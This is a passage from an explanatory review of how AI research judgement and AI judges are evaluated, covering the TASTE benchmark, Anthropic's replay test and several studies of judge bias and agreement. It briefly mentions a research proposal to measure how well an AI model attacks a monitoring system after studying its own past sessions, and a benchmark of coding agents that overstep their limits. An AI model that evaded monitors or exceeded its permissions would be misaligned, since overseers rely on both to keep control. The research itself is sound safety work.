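- *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the UCB test with three buttons and two models of 7 billion parameters. They turned correct reasoning into the correct action 41.6% and 50.3% of the time. But their reasoning was correct in fewer than 17% of steps, so for these models not knowing was the larger problem.
- *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gave models a record showing that a source reported the opposite of every result. Qwen models that correctly called the source a liar still followed its report more than 80% of the time. The two questions came in separate prompts, however, so a model choosing an option did not have its own diagnosis in front of it.
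- In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b moved around a grid. In three examples, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then went that way. Three examples show that this can happen but not how often.

All these models are small, and the gap is different in a stronger one. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested models in household and customer service situations where four facts determine the correct action, and separately tested whether each model knew those facts. When three fast decision models chose wrongly, they had all four facts right in 97% to 100% of cases. GPT-6.1, which reasons before answering, chose correctly 92.8% of the time when it worked from the record of events and every time when it received the facts directly. It had all four facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. Most of its errors came from misreading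 the situation, so a developer would need to improve how it reads the record rather than how it applies the rules.

### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

A bandit score combines two abilities, because an agent that picks a bad button may have collected too little evidence or misinterpreted what it had. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre et al., 2026) separates these abilities with a four-button game. One button shows red 90% of the time, and each of the others shows red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, earning nothing, and then names the biased button. In some rounds, up to three buttons are unavailable.

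Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If button A shows red, its chance rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%. Pressing A again raises this to about 52% if it shows red and lowers it to about 11% if it shows green. The best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be biased in each round, then name the most likely button at the end. It succeeds in 67.8% of games.

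Guiomar and colleagues then calculated how often each player would have succeeded by drawing the best conclusion from the evidence they had collected. Suppose this figure is 60% for a player who actually succeeds in 50% of games. The player loses 7.8 percentage points by collecting poor evidence and another 10 by misinterpreting it.

The 46 people who finished the study succeeded in about 61% of their games, roughly as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning. Several models interpreted evidence at least as well as the people, but every model collected worse evidence, although for one the difference could be due to chance. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from misinterpretation by an average of 10.9 points, but the loss from poor evidence by only 3.0. At least for gpt-oss-20b, this was not because the model reasoned less about collecting evidence,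 since it wrote more reasoning when choosing a button to press than when naming the biased one.

The newest models may have closed this gap, and the game is very simple, but the distinction still matters for tests of research judgement. In the investigation of the crashing jobs, the agent gathers evidence when it chooses which log to open and draws a conclusion when it names the faulty flag. An agent that is good at drawing conclusions may be much weaker at gathering evidence, which is the skill most next-step tests measure.

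### Anthropic's replay test

Real research does not come with known probabilities, so in *When AI builds itself* Anthropic instead replayed decisions that its own researchers had made. The test had five steps:

1. Anthropic collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing.
2. It found 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour, meaning a direction that led the session off course before it recovered.
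3. It showed various Claude models only the work from before the detour.
4. It asked each model what it would do next.
5. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

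With 129 moments, the 95% margin of error is 8.6 percentage points for Opus 4.5 (1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 129)) and 8.3 points for Mythos Preview. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 60% for Opus 4.5 and from 56% to 72% for Mythos Preview. If the two results were independent, the 13-point improvement would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is probably real but could be very small. Both models faced the same moments, which may make the comparison more precise, depending on how often the judge's verdicts on the two models differed.

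Anthropic uses the researcher's choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models over time and calls the result an early signal. It says this is not a like-for-like comparison between models and people, because it chose moments at which the researcher's decision had room for improvement. The 51% therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 was as good as Anthropic's researchers.

The result depends heavily on which moments are selected. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were a detour and the rest were strong moments, a model that won 64% of detours and 20% of strong moments would beat the researcher 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24% of the time overall. It would win more than half of all decisions only if over two thirds of them were detours.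 This calculation is rough, since many decisions are neither detours nor especially strong. A model also cannot beat the researcher's strong move by proposing the same one.

### What the judge's hindsight does to the score

The repair example shows how such a test can score the better decision lower when the judge knows the outcome. Suppose that in 100 sessions a researcher correctly tries fix A first because it has a 60% chance of working. A works in 60 sessions. In the other 40 it fails, and the session appears to have gone off course for an hour. An evaluator collects only those 40 and asks a judge who knows that A failed to compare a model's choice with the researcher's. A model that would also have tried A never beats the researcher, while a model that would have gone straight to B wins all 40, although its choice has a regret of 48 minutes.

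Some of Anthropic's 129 detours were probably bad decisions on the evidence available at the time, such as ignoring a warning in a log. Others may have been sensible attempts that failed. A judge who knows the outcome can easily confuse the two, as Baron and Hershey's students did. AI judges can also be swayed by irrelevant information. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge model checked a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved correctly. It still failed the run, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99, because a supposed expert had told it beforehand that something was wrong.

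Anthropic presents the 127 strong moments as a check on the judge's bias. They show that the judge does not simply prefer whatever a model suggests, which is a concern when a Claude judges other Claudes. They are much weaker evidence against hindsight bias, because a judge that graded only by how the session ended would also side against the researcher after a detour and with the researcher after a strong move.

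Hindsight also affects what Anthropic calls the "practical ceiling", the score of an "ideal" answer written by a model given the whole session, including the ending. In the repair example, knowing which fix was needed would bring the average time to 1.8 hours. The best possible decision without that knowledge takes 2.2 hours, and even perfect judgement could not remove the difference. The gap between a model's score and the ceiling therefore reflects both poor decisions and information that was unavailable at the time.

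The comparison can also be unfair in either direction. The researcher's step happened, with all its delays and complications, but the judge has to imagine how the model's would have gone. A suggestion that sounds sensible might have failed for reasons that never came up because nobody tried it. The experiments on stated rules suggest that a model might also propose a good step but not take it when working as an agent. The model is at a disadvantage, though, if the researcher knew things that never appeared in the session, such as a colleague's earlier failure with the same idea.

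These problems weaken the comparison with people more than the comparison between models. Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview faced the same moments and the same kind of judge, so the rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the newer model more often proposes steps that look right in hindsight. Better judgement would produce that rise, but so would more knowledge of common faults or a greater tendency to propose something other than the obvious next step. That tendency helps in this set of cases because the obvious step may often have failed.

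Evaluators could distinguish these explanations by restarting each session from a saved copy and carrying out each proposal several times. This would replace the outcomes the judge imagines with an estimate of each proposal's expected value, but small differences would take many runs to detect, and some sessions could not be restored. An easier change would be to hide the ending from the judge, who would then have to compare the proposals using the evidence the researcher had.

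## Using expert opinion as the standard

Someone has to decide whether a research proposal deserves months of work before anyone knows what the work will find, whereas the judge in Anthropic's replay test could see how each session had ended. Nobody ever learns what the rejected proposals would have produced. Evaluators therefore ask experienced researchers which proposals they prefer, and score a model by how often it agrees with them.

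Experts often disagree. If two experts give opposite answers, a model's score depends on which answer the evaluator recorded as correct.

### How TASTE collects opinions

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for four-month projects in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each one. Baig and colleagues added questions of their own and kept 45 in total. Claude then wrote 80 new proposals for each question and, with some human feedback, narrowed these to three, favouring those most like the human-written ones. This left 135 proposals of 200 to 250 words.

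One question is how to anticipate attacks on a monitoring system when nobody has designed tests for them. One proposed answer is to measure whether an AI model attacks the system more successfully after reading records of its own earlier sessions, which reveal details such as response delays.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher) and rated their confidence on that question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher revised their own scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes of reading and four minutes of discussion per proposal.

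The two pairs never spoke to each other, so Baig and colleagues could check whether a researcher's preferences matched those of people who had not influenced that researcher. The table shows how often the preferences matched for two proposals answering the same question. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
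| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experienced researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. After discussion, overall agreement fell to 49%. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for strongly confident preferences after discussion, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues kept only these comparisons, so the rise from 53% to 68% describes about a fifth of the data.

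It is also hard to tell from this table how much the discussion contributed. Among strongly confident researchers, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The evidence is better for proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. When such proposals answered different questions, agreement among strongly confident researchers rose from 59% before discussion to 79% after it.

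### From scores to 92 pairs

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues used only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion and that reflected a score gap of at least two points. The two proposals in a pair could answer different questions, because the researchers had scored all the proposals on the same scale. These criteria gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals.

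To estimate how well a human expert would do on these pairs, Baig and colleagues needed opinions from researchers other than the two who had produced the label. When the proposals answered different questions, often no outsider had scored both, so the team used scores from whichever outsiders had rated each one. If proposal A is labelled better than proposal B, and one outsider gave A a 4 while another gave B a 2, that counts as agreement. Ties do not count. By this method, outsiders agreed with the labels on 77% of the 85 pairs where a comparison was possible.

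The 77% figure is uncertain. It depends partly on which pairs the cap removed, and random removals gave figures from 70% to 82%. Mixing the scores of harsh and generous raters also adds noise. When Baig and colleagues counted only pairs in which the same outsider had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but only 50 pairs qualified.

Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels in TASTE, including 38 from one of them, and four raters supplied none. A model's score on TASTE therefore largely measures how often it agrees with those three researchers.

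### What a score of 60% means

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the labels most often, on 60% of the pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol matched them on 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest, on 41%.

With 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error on 60% is 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Its score is 10 points above chance and 17 below the human estimate, which puts it 37% of the way from chance to the human estimate. The human estimate has a margin of about 9 points. If the two estimates are independent, the 17-point gap has a margin of about 13 points, so it is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. Some proposals appear in up to ten pairs, so the true margins are wider than these.

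Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. A model that guessed at random would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, so if all 19 had guessed independently, there would be an even chance of at least one scoring that high. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not guessing, because its score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest level to 60% at the highest. When it rated each proposal without seeing the alternative, its score also rose with effort, from 46% to 58%.

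The models' ranking depends on how the question is worded. In the main test, the model had to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. When asked for its own judgement instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, overtaking Fable 5, which stayed at 60%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, also reached 62%, although much of that came from the few proposals that appear most often. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 66% after reading the researchers' instructions and examples of their past ratings. However, giving models examples does not necessarily improve their judgement. Baig and colleagues found from the models' written justifications that the models often just looked up which techniques a given researcher tended to like.

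Some of Fable 5's errors come from judging proposals by how well they answer the question. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, were to judge the quality of the idea instead. The models' justifications still relied on the question 42% of the time when both proposals answered the same one, compared with 5% when they answered different ones. Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall agreement of 60%, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question, where guessing would have given 9. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. A developer could probably correct this habit without improving the model's taste in research.

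The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers behind the 77% figure had each discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models worked alone. Before discussion, strongly confident researchers agreed on only 59% of pairs with different questions and a two-point gap. This figure is not directly comparable with Fable 5's score, because the labels were also noisier at that stage, but it suggests that one researcher working alone for six minutes would not reach 77% either.

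Finally, four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Removing them leaves 52 pairs. On those, the human estimate falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. An 8-point gap on 52 pairs is well within the margin of error.

### What the filter removes

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and classified the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 6%, both found it confusing; in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work; and in 5%, it was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question. A conversation can clear up most of these disagreements. But 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and another 21% from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty matter. The remaining 19% had other causes.

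So at least 44% of the disagreements were differences of opinion between people who had understood the proposal. Deliberative judgement has to deal with such differences, but filtering for confidence and large score gaps tends to remove them. TASTE never pairs a proposal that a researcher scored 3 with one they scored 4, although close calls are common, since 72% of all scores were 2s or 3s. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell which of two proposals one confident researcher considered clearly better. A model that fails at this will probably do badly on close calls too, but success doesn't show that a model would do well on them.

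Some disagreement remained after filtering. On 63 of the 92 pairs, most outside opinions supported the label, and on 16 most opposed it. The other 13 were split or tied.

An evaluator who wanted to keep the contested pairs could ask the model to forecast how likely a researcher is to prefer proposal A, instead of asking which proposal is better. If three of four researchers prefer A, the best forecast is 75%, and a model that answers 95% loses points for overconfidence. This would work well only with more than four researchers per pair, because a three-to-one split is weak evidence of how the whole field would divide.

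### Agreement and being right

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each researcher identifies it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

If *q* is 0.8, two researchers agree 68% of the time, the same rate as in TASTE before the filter for score gaps. If they agree 77% of the time, *q* is about 0.87. On these assumptions, a model that always identified the better proposal would match only 87% of the labels, and a model that scored 95% would be reproducing some of the researchers' mistakes. A model can therefore score above the human estimate of 77%, which measures how often researchers agree rather than how often they are right.

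The assumption of independence is doubtful. The ten researchers all came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and they have probably read many of the same papers. If their field overrates a technique, they will all make the same mistake, and a model can score highly by learning what is in fashion. The choice of proposals may add to this problem, because Claude favoured those that resembled what researchers had already written. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that this made the proposals less novel. The benchmark was therefore less likely to include unfamiliar ideas that would have worked but that experts would dismiss.

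The only way to test who was right would be to carry out the proposals, and even that would give imperfect evidence, because a good proposal can turn out badly.

### Citations and test scripts as alternatives

A benchmark can avoid collecting opinions by using traces that experts leave anyway. Baig and colleagues cite TastyBench, which Parv Mahajan and two co-authors published in 2025, among earlier attempts. Its ground truth is citation velocity, the number of citations a paper gains per month, measured over the paper's first 15 months.

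Mahajan and his co-authors had language models rank 38 papers from early 2024 about using reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to improve language models. Each model saw only the core idea of each paper, taken from the abstract, and its ranking came from predicting which paper would do better in many pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally poor at predicting the true order, and longer summaries of the methods did not help much. When Gemini read each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one. But those sections often discuss the results, so Gemini was no longer judging an untested idea. With only 38 papers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.72.

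No person took the test, so the poor results may mean that a short description of an idea contains too little information for anyone to predict its citations. Citation counts draw on far more researchers than TASTE's ten, but researchers also cite papers because the authors are famous, because the code is easy to reuse or because they want to refute the claims. Two proposals of equal merit can therefore have very different citation velocities, and a model with excellent taste would still get many pairs wrong.

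In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) use expert opinion earlier in the process. They asked researchers, from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students, to write tasks that people find easy and agents tend to get wrong. The researchers also defined what counts as a correct answer, and a test script checks for it. The resulting benchmark, AARRI-Bench, has 82 tasks, and Wang and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and harness on it.

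In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript whose data are fabricated. All the reported results end in the same decimal digits, which almost never happens with real measurements, and the instructions call for a low score if there is any serious problem. Only Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness noticed the fabrication. The same model in another harness, Hermes Agent, missed it but listed many smaller flaws. Another task tests whether an agent stops proposing research directions already rejected. Opus 4.7 in Hermes Agent submitted essentially one rejected idea in two wordings.

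The best combination, Opus 4.7 in a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent, passed 68.3% of the tasks. The same model passed 62.2% in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues suggest that complex harnesses distract strong models, but the difference is only 5 tasks out of 82, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The category closest to deliberative judgement, which they call "mindset", covers disagreeing with instructions and recognising dead ends. Opus 4.7 passed 76.9% of these tasks in each of the three harnesses. The published percentages are consistent with 13 tasks in this category, of which Opus 4.7 would have passed 10.

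AARRI-Bench has a firmer standard than TASTE in cases like the fabricated data, because once someone points out the repeated digits, nobody is likely to dispute them. The more a task depends on taste, such as telling a real advance from work that merely pleases reviewers, the more its answer reflects the opinion of whoever wrote it. Wang and colleagues report neither how often researchers agree on the answers nor a human score to compare with the agents'. They acknowledge that their scripts rely heavily on matching patterns in the text, so an agent that makes the right point in unexpected words may fail. Because they chose tasks that agents find difficult, a pass rate of 68.3% does not mean that agents can do about two thirds of a research intern's work.

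### Experts reviewing finished work

Experts can also judge completed research, which gives them far more information than a 200-word proposal and lets them check whether the experiments support the conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished work and had the original authors assess the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results.

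Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail at such work. Even if the authors would accept half of all such results, they would reject two in a row one time in four. After months on the question, the authors know it better than anyone else and can spot errors an outsider would miss. But they have already settled on their own approach, and may hold a different but defensible one to a higher standard. Independent reviewers who did not know whether a person or an agent had done the work could check for this.

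Expert review of the newest models has found a similar combination of strong technical work and weaker judgement. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. The release included a system card, which is a company's report on a new model's abilities and risks. For the card's section on biological risk, people used the model on research problems for up to 16 hours, and graders assessed their reports. The two scenarios concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and rare-earth elements.

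The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished in time without it. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers with only a shallow connection to the problem and overstating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic concludes that the model is highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at estimating novelty and at telling which technical details matter.

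These findings concern people working with a model, so the participants may be responsible for some of the faults, because they could have rejected weak ideas and did not. They also reported operational problems with the software, which could have lowered the quality of the reports. The estimates of time saved are guesses about how long the task would have taken without the tool, which people who have just relied on it may find hard to imagine. The criticism of the model's judgement does not depend on such guesses, because a reader can check whether a cited paper is relevant or whether someone has already published an idea.

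Small panels are a further weakness. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of the card for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, objects that Anthropic's conclusions about chemical and biological risk rested mostly on the model's failure to show expert reviewers good strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. There may have been fewer than ten reviewers, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The critique also objects that Anthropic did not ask outside organisations to verify the result. Three experts may well be right, but three verdicts are too few to show how often other experts would disagree.

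## Using AI models as judges

Large tests need far more grading than a panel of experts can do. ShellBench made 531 attempts at each task, and its judge-graded tasks have 721 criteria in total, so grading every attempt takes about 383,000 decisions. At a minute each, one person would need more than three years of full-time work. Koc and colleagues therefore used a judge model.

### What the judge sees

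A judge model receives the task, a record of the agent's work and a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The evaluator decides whether the record is the written plan, the whole trajectory, the final state of the files or only the agent's last message. The evaluator may also supply a reference answer, as Sun and colleagues do for the Agent Planning Benchmark. A reference answer helps a judge that could not find the answer itself, but it can also lead the judge to reject a valid alternative. ShellBench does not give its judge a reference answer. Its judge is an agent that opens the files the tested agent created or changed and grades one criterion at a time.

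Some judges also assess recordings of the work in use. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 138 tasks, such as adding features to a browser version of the board game Gomoku. Software runs the finished game in an isolated environment, clicks on it and records the screen. One judge then scores the code from 0 to 10, and another scores the screenshots and recordings on the same scale. The final score is the average of the two.

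In one example, the board had to be 640 pixels wide, give or take 4, which a script could have measured. The judge that read the code found that the board was 600 pixels wide and off-centre, and gave it a score of 2. The judge that looked at the pictures marked the size and position as correct, and gave it an 8. The average of 5 is below the pass mark of 6, but the second judge alone would have passed the work.

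In absolute scoring, a judge gives each piece of work its own score, which depends on how strict the judge is. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, had three judges grade the same plans. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans averaged 0.415 with GPT-5.6 as the judge, 0.437 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.494 with Claude Opus 5. The three judges ranked the ten tested models in nearly the same order, but GPT-5.6 scored Gemini 3.1 Pro below DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Claude Opus 5 scored it slightly above.

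In pairwise choice, the judge only picks the better of two answers, so its strictness matters much less. However, the better plan may still be useless, and the judge may favour whichever answer comes first.

### Faults outside the judge's view

A judge that sees only part of a run may appear to detect faults that are not visible in that part. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests this with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handles refund requests correctly, and software then inserts a single fault into a run, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Of the 300 faults, 200 leave the agent's final reply unchanged, 50 add an invented promise to it, and 50 make the agent stop too early. The table shows how often each judge reported a fault.

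| Judge | Faults that leave the reply unchanged | Invented promises | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only request and reply | 55% | 50% | 33% |
| Same model, checks every step | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| Same model, majority of three votes | 100% | 16% | 1% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, checks every step | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Program with eight rules | 75% | 0% | 0% |

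The judge flagged 55% of the faults in the first row, but it flagged the correct runs behind them equally often. In each pair, it read exactly the same text for the faulty run and the correct one. It was flagging certain kinds of request whether or not the run contained a fault. The smaller model flagged almost everything, so an evaluator who measured only the share of faults found would rank the worst judge first. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the rate at which a judge flags the correct originals from the share of faults it finds.

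How well a judge finds faults depends on its instructions as well as on what it is shown. The larger model overlooked most of the invented promises in the reply when it was told to check every step. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it was worse at finding the other faults.

These judges were small models reading short runs, and long runs bring further problems. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has judges assess computer-operating agents step by step, over runs of hundreds of steps. Some judge models returned errors because a run contained too many images or too much text. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) studies coding agents that overstep their limits, and its judges disagreed with people mostly about runs with exceptionally long logs. *OmniStepBench* (2026) used a second judge to audit favourable scores and found 143 that the evidence did not support. The first judge had often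 taken a plausible description of work as proof that the agent had done it.

### Comparing a judge with people

Evaluators usually validate a judge by having people grade a sample of the same work, but the raw rate of agreement can mislead. If 5% of runs are faulty, a judge that passes every run agrees with people 95% of the time yet finds no faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges of agents that handle transactions, therefore considers separately whether a judge ranks answers as people do and what it misses.

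Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. On ShellBench, the judge agreed with people on 89.9% of 278 sampled decisions. It passed 71% of them and people passed 73%, so they would have agreed on about 60% by chance, and kappa is 0.75. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference on 84.9% of one benchmark's cases, but its kappa was only 0.51.

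Kappa can also understate agreement when faults are rare. If a judge and a person each flag two runs out of 100, with no overlap, they agree on 96 runs, but kappa is about −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* found this pattern with Gemini 3 Flash, whose kappa was 0.85 for one kind of violation and slightly below zero for two others.

It is fair to expect a judge to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests everyday digital work, the kappa for rubric scores was 0.63 between the judge and people, and 0.64 between people. On whether web pages supported an agent's claims, the figures were 0.71 and 0.81. In *MA-Bench*, the judge's kappa with the majority of experts was 0.54, while pairs of experts averaged 0.43. A majority's verdict is more stable than one expert's, so the higher figure does not show that the judge is better than an expert.

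Agreement is higher when the criteria are concrete. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge working inside a coding harness agreed with a person on 96% of 941 decisions. Two runs of the judge differed from each other about as often as either differed from the person. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.93 on 50 tasks.

Judges do much worse at identifying why an agent failed. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) had two judges assign the failures of phone-operating agents to six classes, including planning and finding the right item on the screen. They chose the same class in only 25.9% of 4,525 runs, with a kappa of 0.056. One judge's labels are therefore weak evidence that most failures come from poor planning.

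*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

### Family, order and length

A judge may favour answers from its own family of models. This is hard to measure because a Qwen judge that prefers Qwen's answers may be right. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, addressed this by comparing different judges' views of the same answers. They collected 9,312 judgements using four older families of open-weight models. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four families showed such a preference, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

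AI judges differ in whether they favour their own answers or those of related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but that Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *UDA* (2025), some judges overrated their own answers and others underrated them. An evaluator therefore has to measure the particular judge's preference. For example, ShellBench's judge is an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by only 0.6 points. Narrow pass-or-fail criteria probably leave less room for favouritism than a choice between two answers, but even a tiny preference could account for that lead.

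Answer order had a larger effect in Awuni and colleagues' experiment. When they swapped the two answers, the judges named a different winner in 55.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. An evaluator can run both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but here that would turn more than half of the comparisons into ties.

A judge comparing trajectories may also prefer the longer one even if its extra steps add nothing. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests for this by damaging a correct trajectory in nine ways and having the judge choose between the original and a damaged version. It also tests whether the judge detects calls to tools that do not exist and wrong inputs to real ones.

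Taking a majority vote among several judges corrects errors that one judge makes alone, but not errors that most of them share. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 90% of the time. In Mohammadi's test, three votes from one model brought no measurable gain. Judges from different model families are less likely to share a preference, but the choice of families also matters. In Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

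### Judging the same plans three times

La Malfa and colleagues measured how much a judge's verdicts vary when everything else stays the same. Their planning system translates requests into PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems, so that a conventional planner can solve them. It then translates the plan back into ordinary language, and GPT-5-mini judges whether the result matches a reference answer.

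GPT-5-mini judged the same set of GPT-5.4's plans three times. On the task of planning a day of meetings, the highest and lowest success rates were 12 percentage points apart. Over seven tasks, the average difference was 6.8 points for GPT-5.4 alone and 3.7 for the full planning system. Individual verdicts may have changed more often than these differences show, because a plan that goes from pass to fail can offset another that goes from fail to pass.

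Some of the results are therefore much more reliable than others. On the meeting task, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3% alone and 81.3% with the planning system, a gap that regrading could erase. On one of PlanBench's logistics tasks, the system raised the score from 49.3% to 100%, an increase too large for variation of this size to explain.

### When checking is easier than solving

La Malfa and colleagues also object that a judge that cannot solve a task may not be able to tell whether a solution is correct. GPT-5-mini itself scored only 24% on the meeting task, where its verdicts on GPT-5.4's plans varied most. But it scored 2% on trip planning, where its verdicts varied by only 2 points. GPT-5.4 failed nearly all of the trip planning tasks, which left little room for variation. A judge can be consistent on tasks it cannot solve, although its verdicts can still be wrong.

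Checking a plan can be easier than producing one. A traveller can visit 20 places in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, but checking that one order fits the opening hours takes only 20 short calculations. The same is true of any planning task with complete rules and known facts, including classical planning, where a validator runs the plan one step at a time.

However, a language model that reads a plan may not carry out those steps. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' plans often look plausible but fail validation. GPT-4's early PlanBench results suggest that it was better at checking plans than at making them, but it was still unreliable at checking, which a simple program does perfectly.

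It is much harder to check that a plan is the best possible, as computing a cost ratio requires, or that a task is impossible. One valid plan would refute a claim of impossibility, but confirming the claim may require an exhaustive search.

No complete set of rules exists for checking a plan to do research or find an unknown fault, so judging such a plan takes much the same knowledge as making one. Models can easily write research proposals, but in TASTE they were poor at predicting which proposals experts prefer.

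### From one criterion to a whole task

A judge that is right about most criteria may still misgrade many tasks. On ShellBench, the judge agrees with people on each criterion 89.9% of the time. At that rate, if its errors are independent, it will agree with them on all the criteria of a five-criterion task only 59% of the time (0.899⁵). For a task with eight criteria, ShellBench's average, the figure is 43%.

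Not every error changes the overall result. For example, an attempt that fails two criteria still fails if the judge misses one. In the sample, people confirmed 94% of the judge's passes. If errors are independent, they would confirm all five passes in about 73% of the five-criterion attempts that the judge passed. They confirmed 80% of its fails, and one confirmed fail is enough to fail an attempt.

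Real errors are not independent, because a judge that misreads a file may get every criterion that depends on that file wrong. If the judge matched people on 98% of criteria in the clearest 80% of attempts and on 57.5% in the rest, its average would still be 89.9%, but all five verdicts would now match in 74% of attempts. With the same average, that share could be anywhere from 49.5%, if no attempt contained more than one error, to 89.9%, if errors always came five at a time. Agreement on single criteria therefore cannot establish accuracy on whole tasks, as Koc and colleagues acknowledge.

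A judge's errors can also cluster by agent. If the judge tends to misread one agent's long reports, adding more tasks will not correct that agent's score. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore warns that an error rate measured on one agent's runs does not generally apply to another's.

### Rules, judges and human reviewers

A program should grade any requirement that has a complete and fixed rule, such as a budget or the width of a board. But overly rigid rules penalise good work. Mohammadi tested a rule requiring the agent to use its tools in a set order. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent had used the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that had broken none of the original eight rules.

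An AI judge that can open files and run the work is useful for checking requirements that are clear to a reader but hard to put into code, such as whether an email reveals a private appointment. A judge that only reads a plan can help a developer compare drafts quickly, as long as the drafts' scores differ by more than they would if the judge graded the same draft twice.

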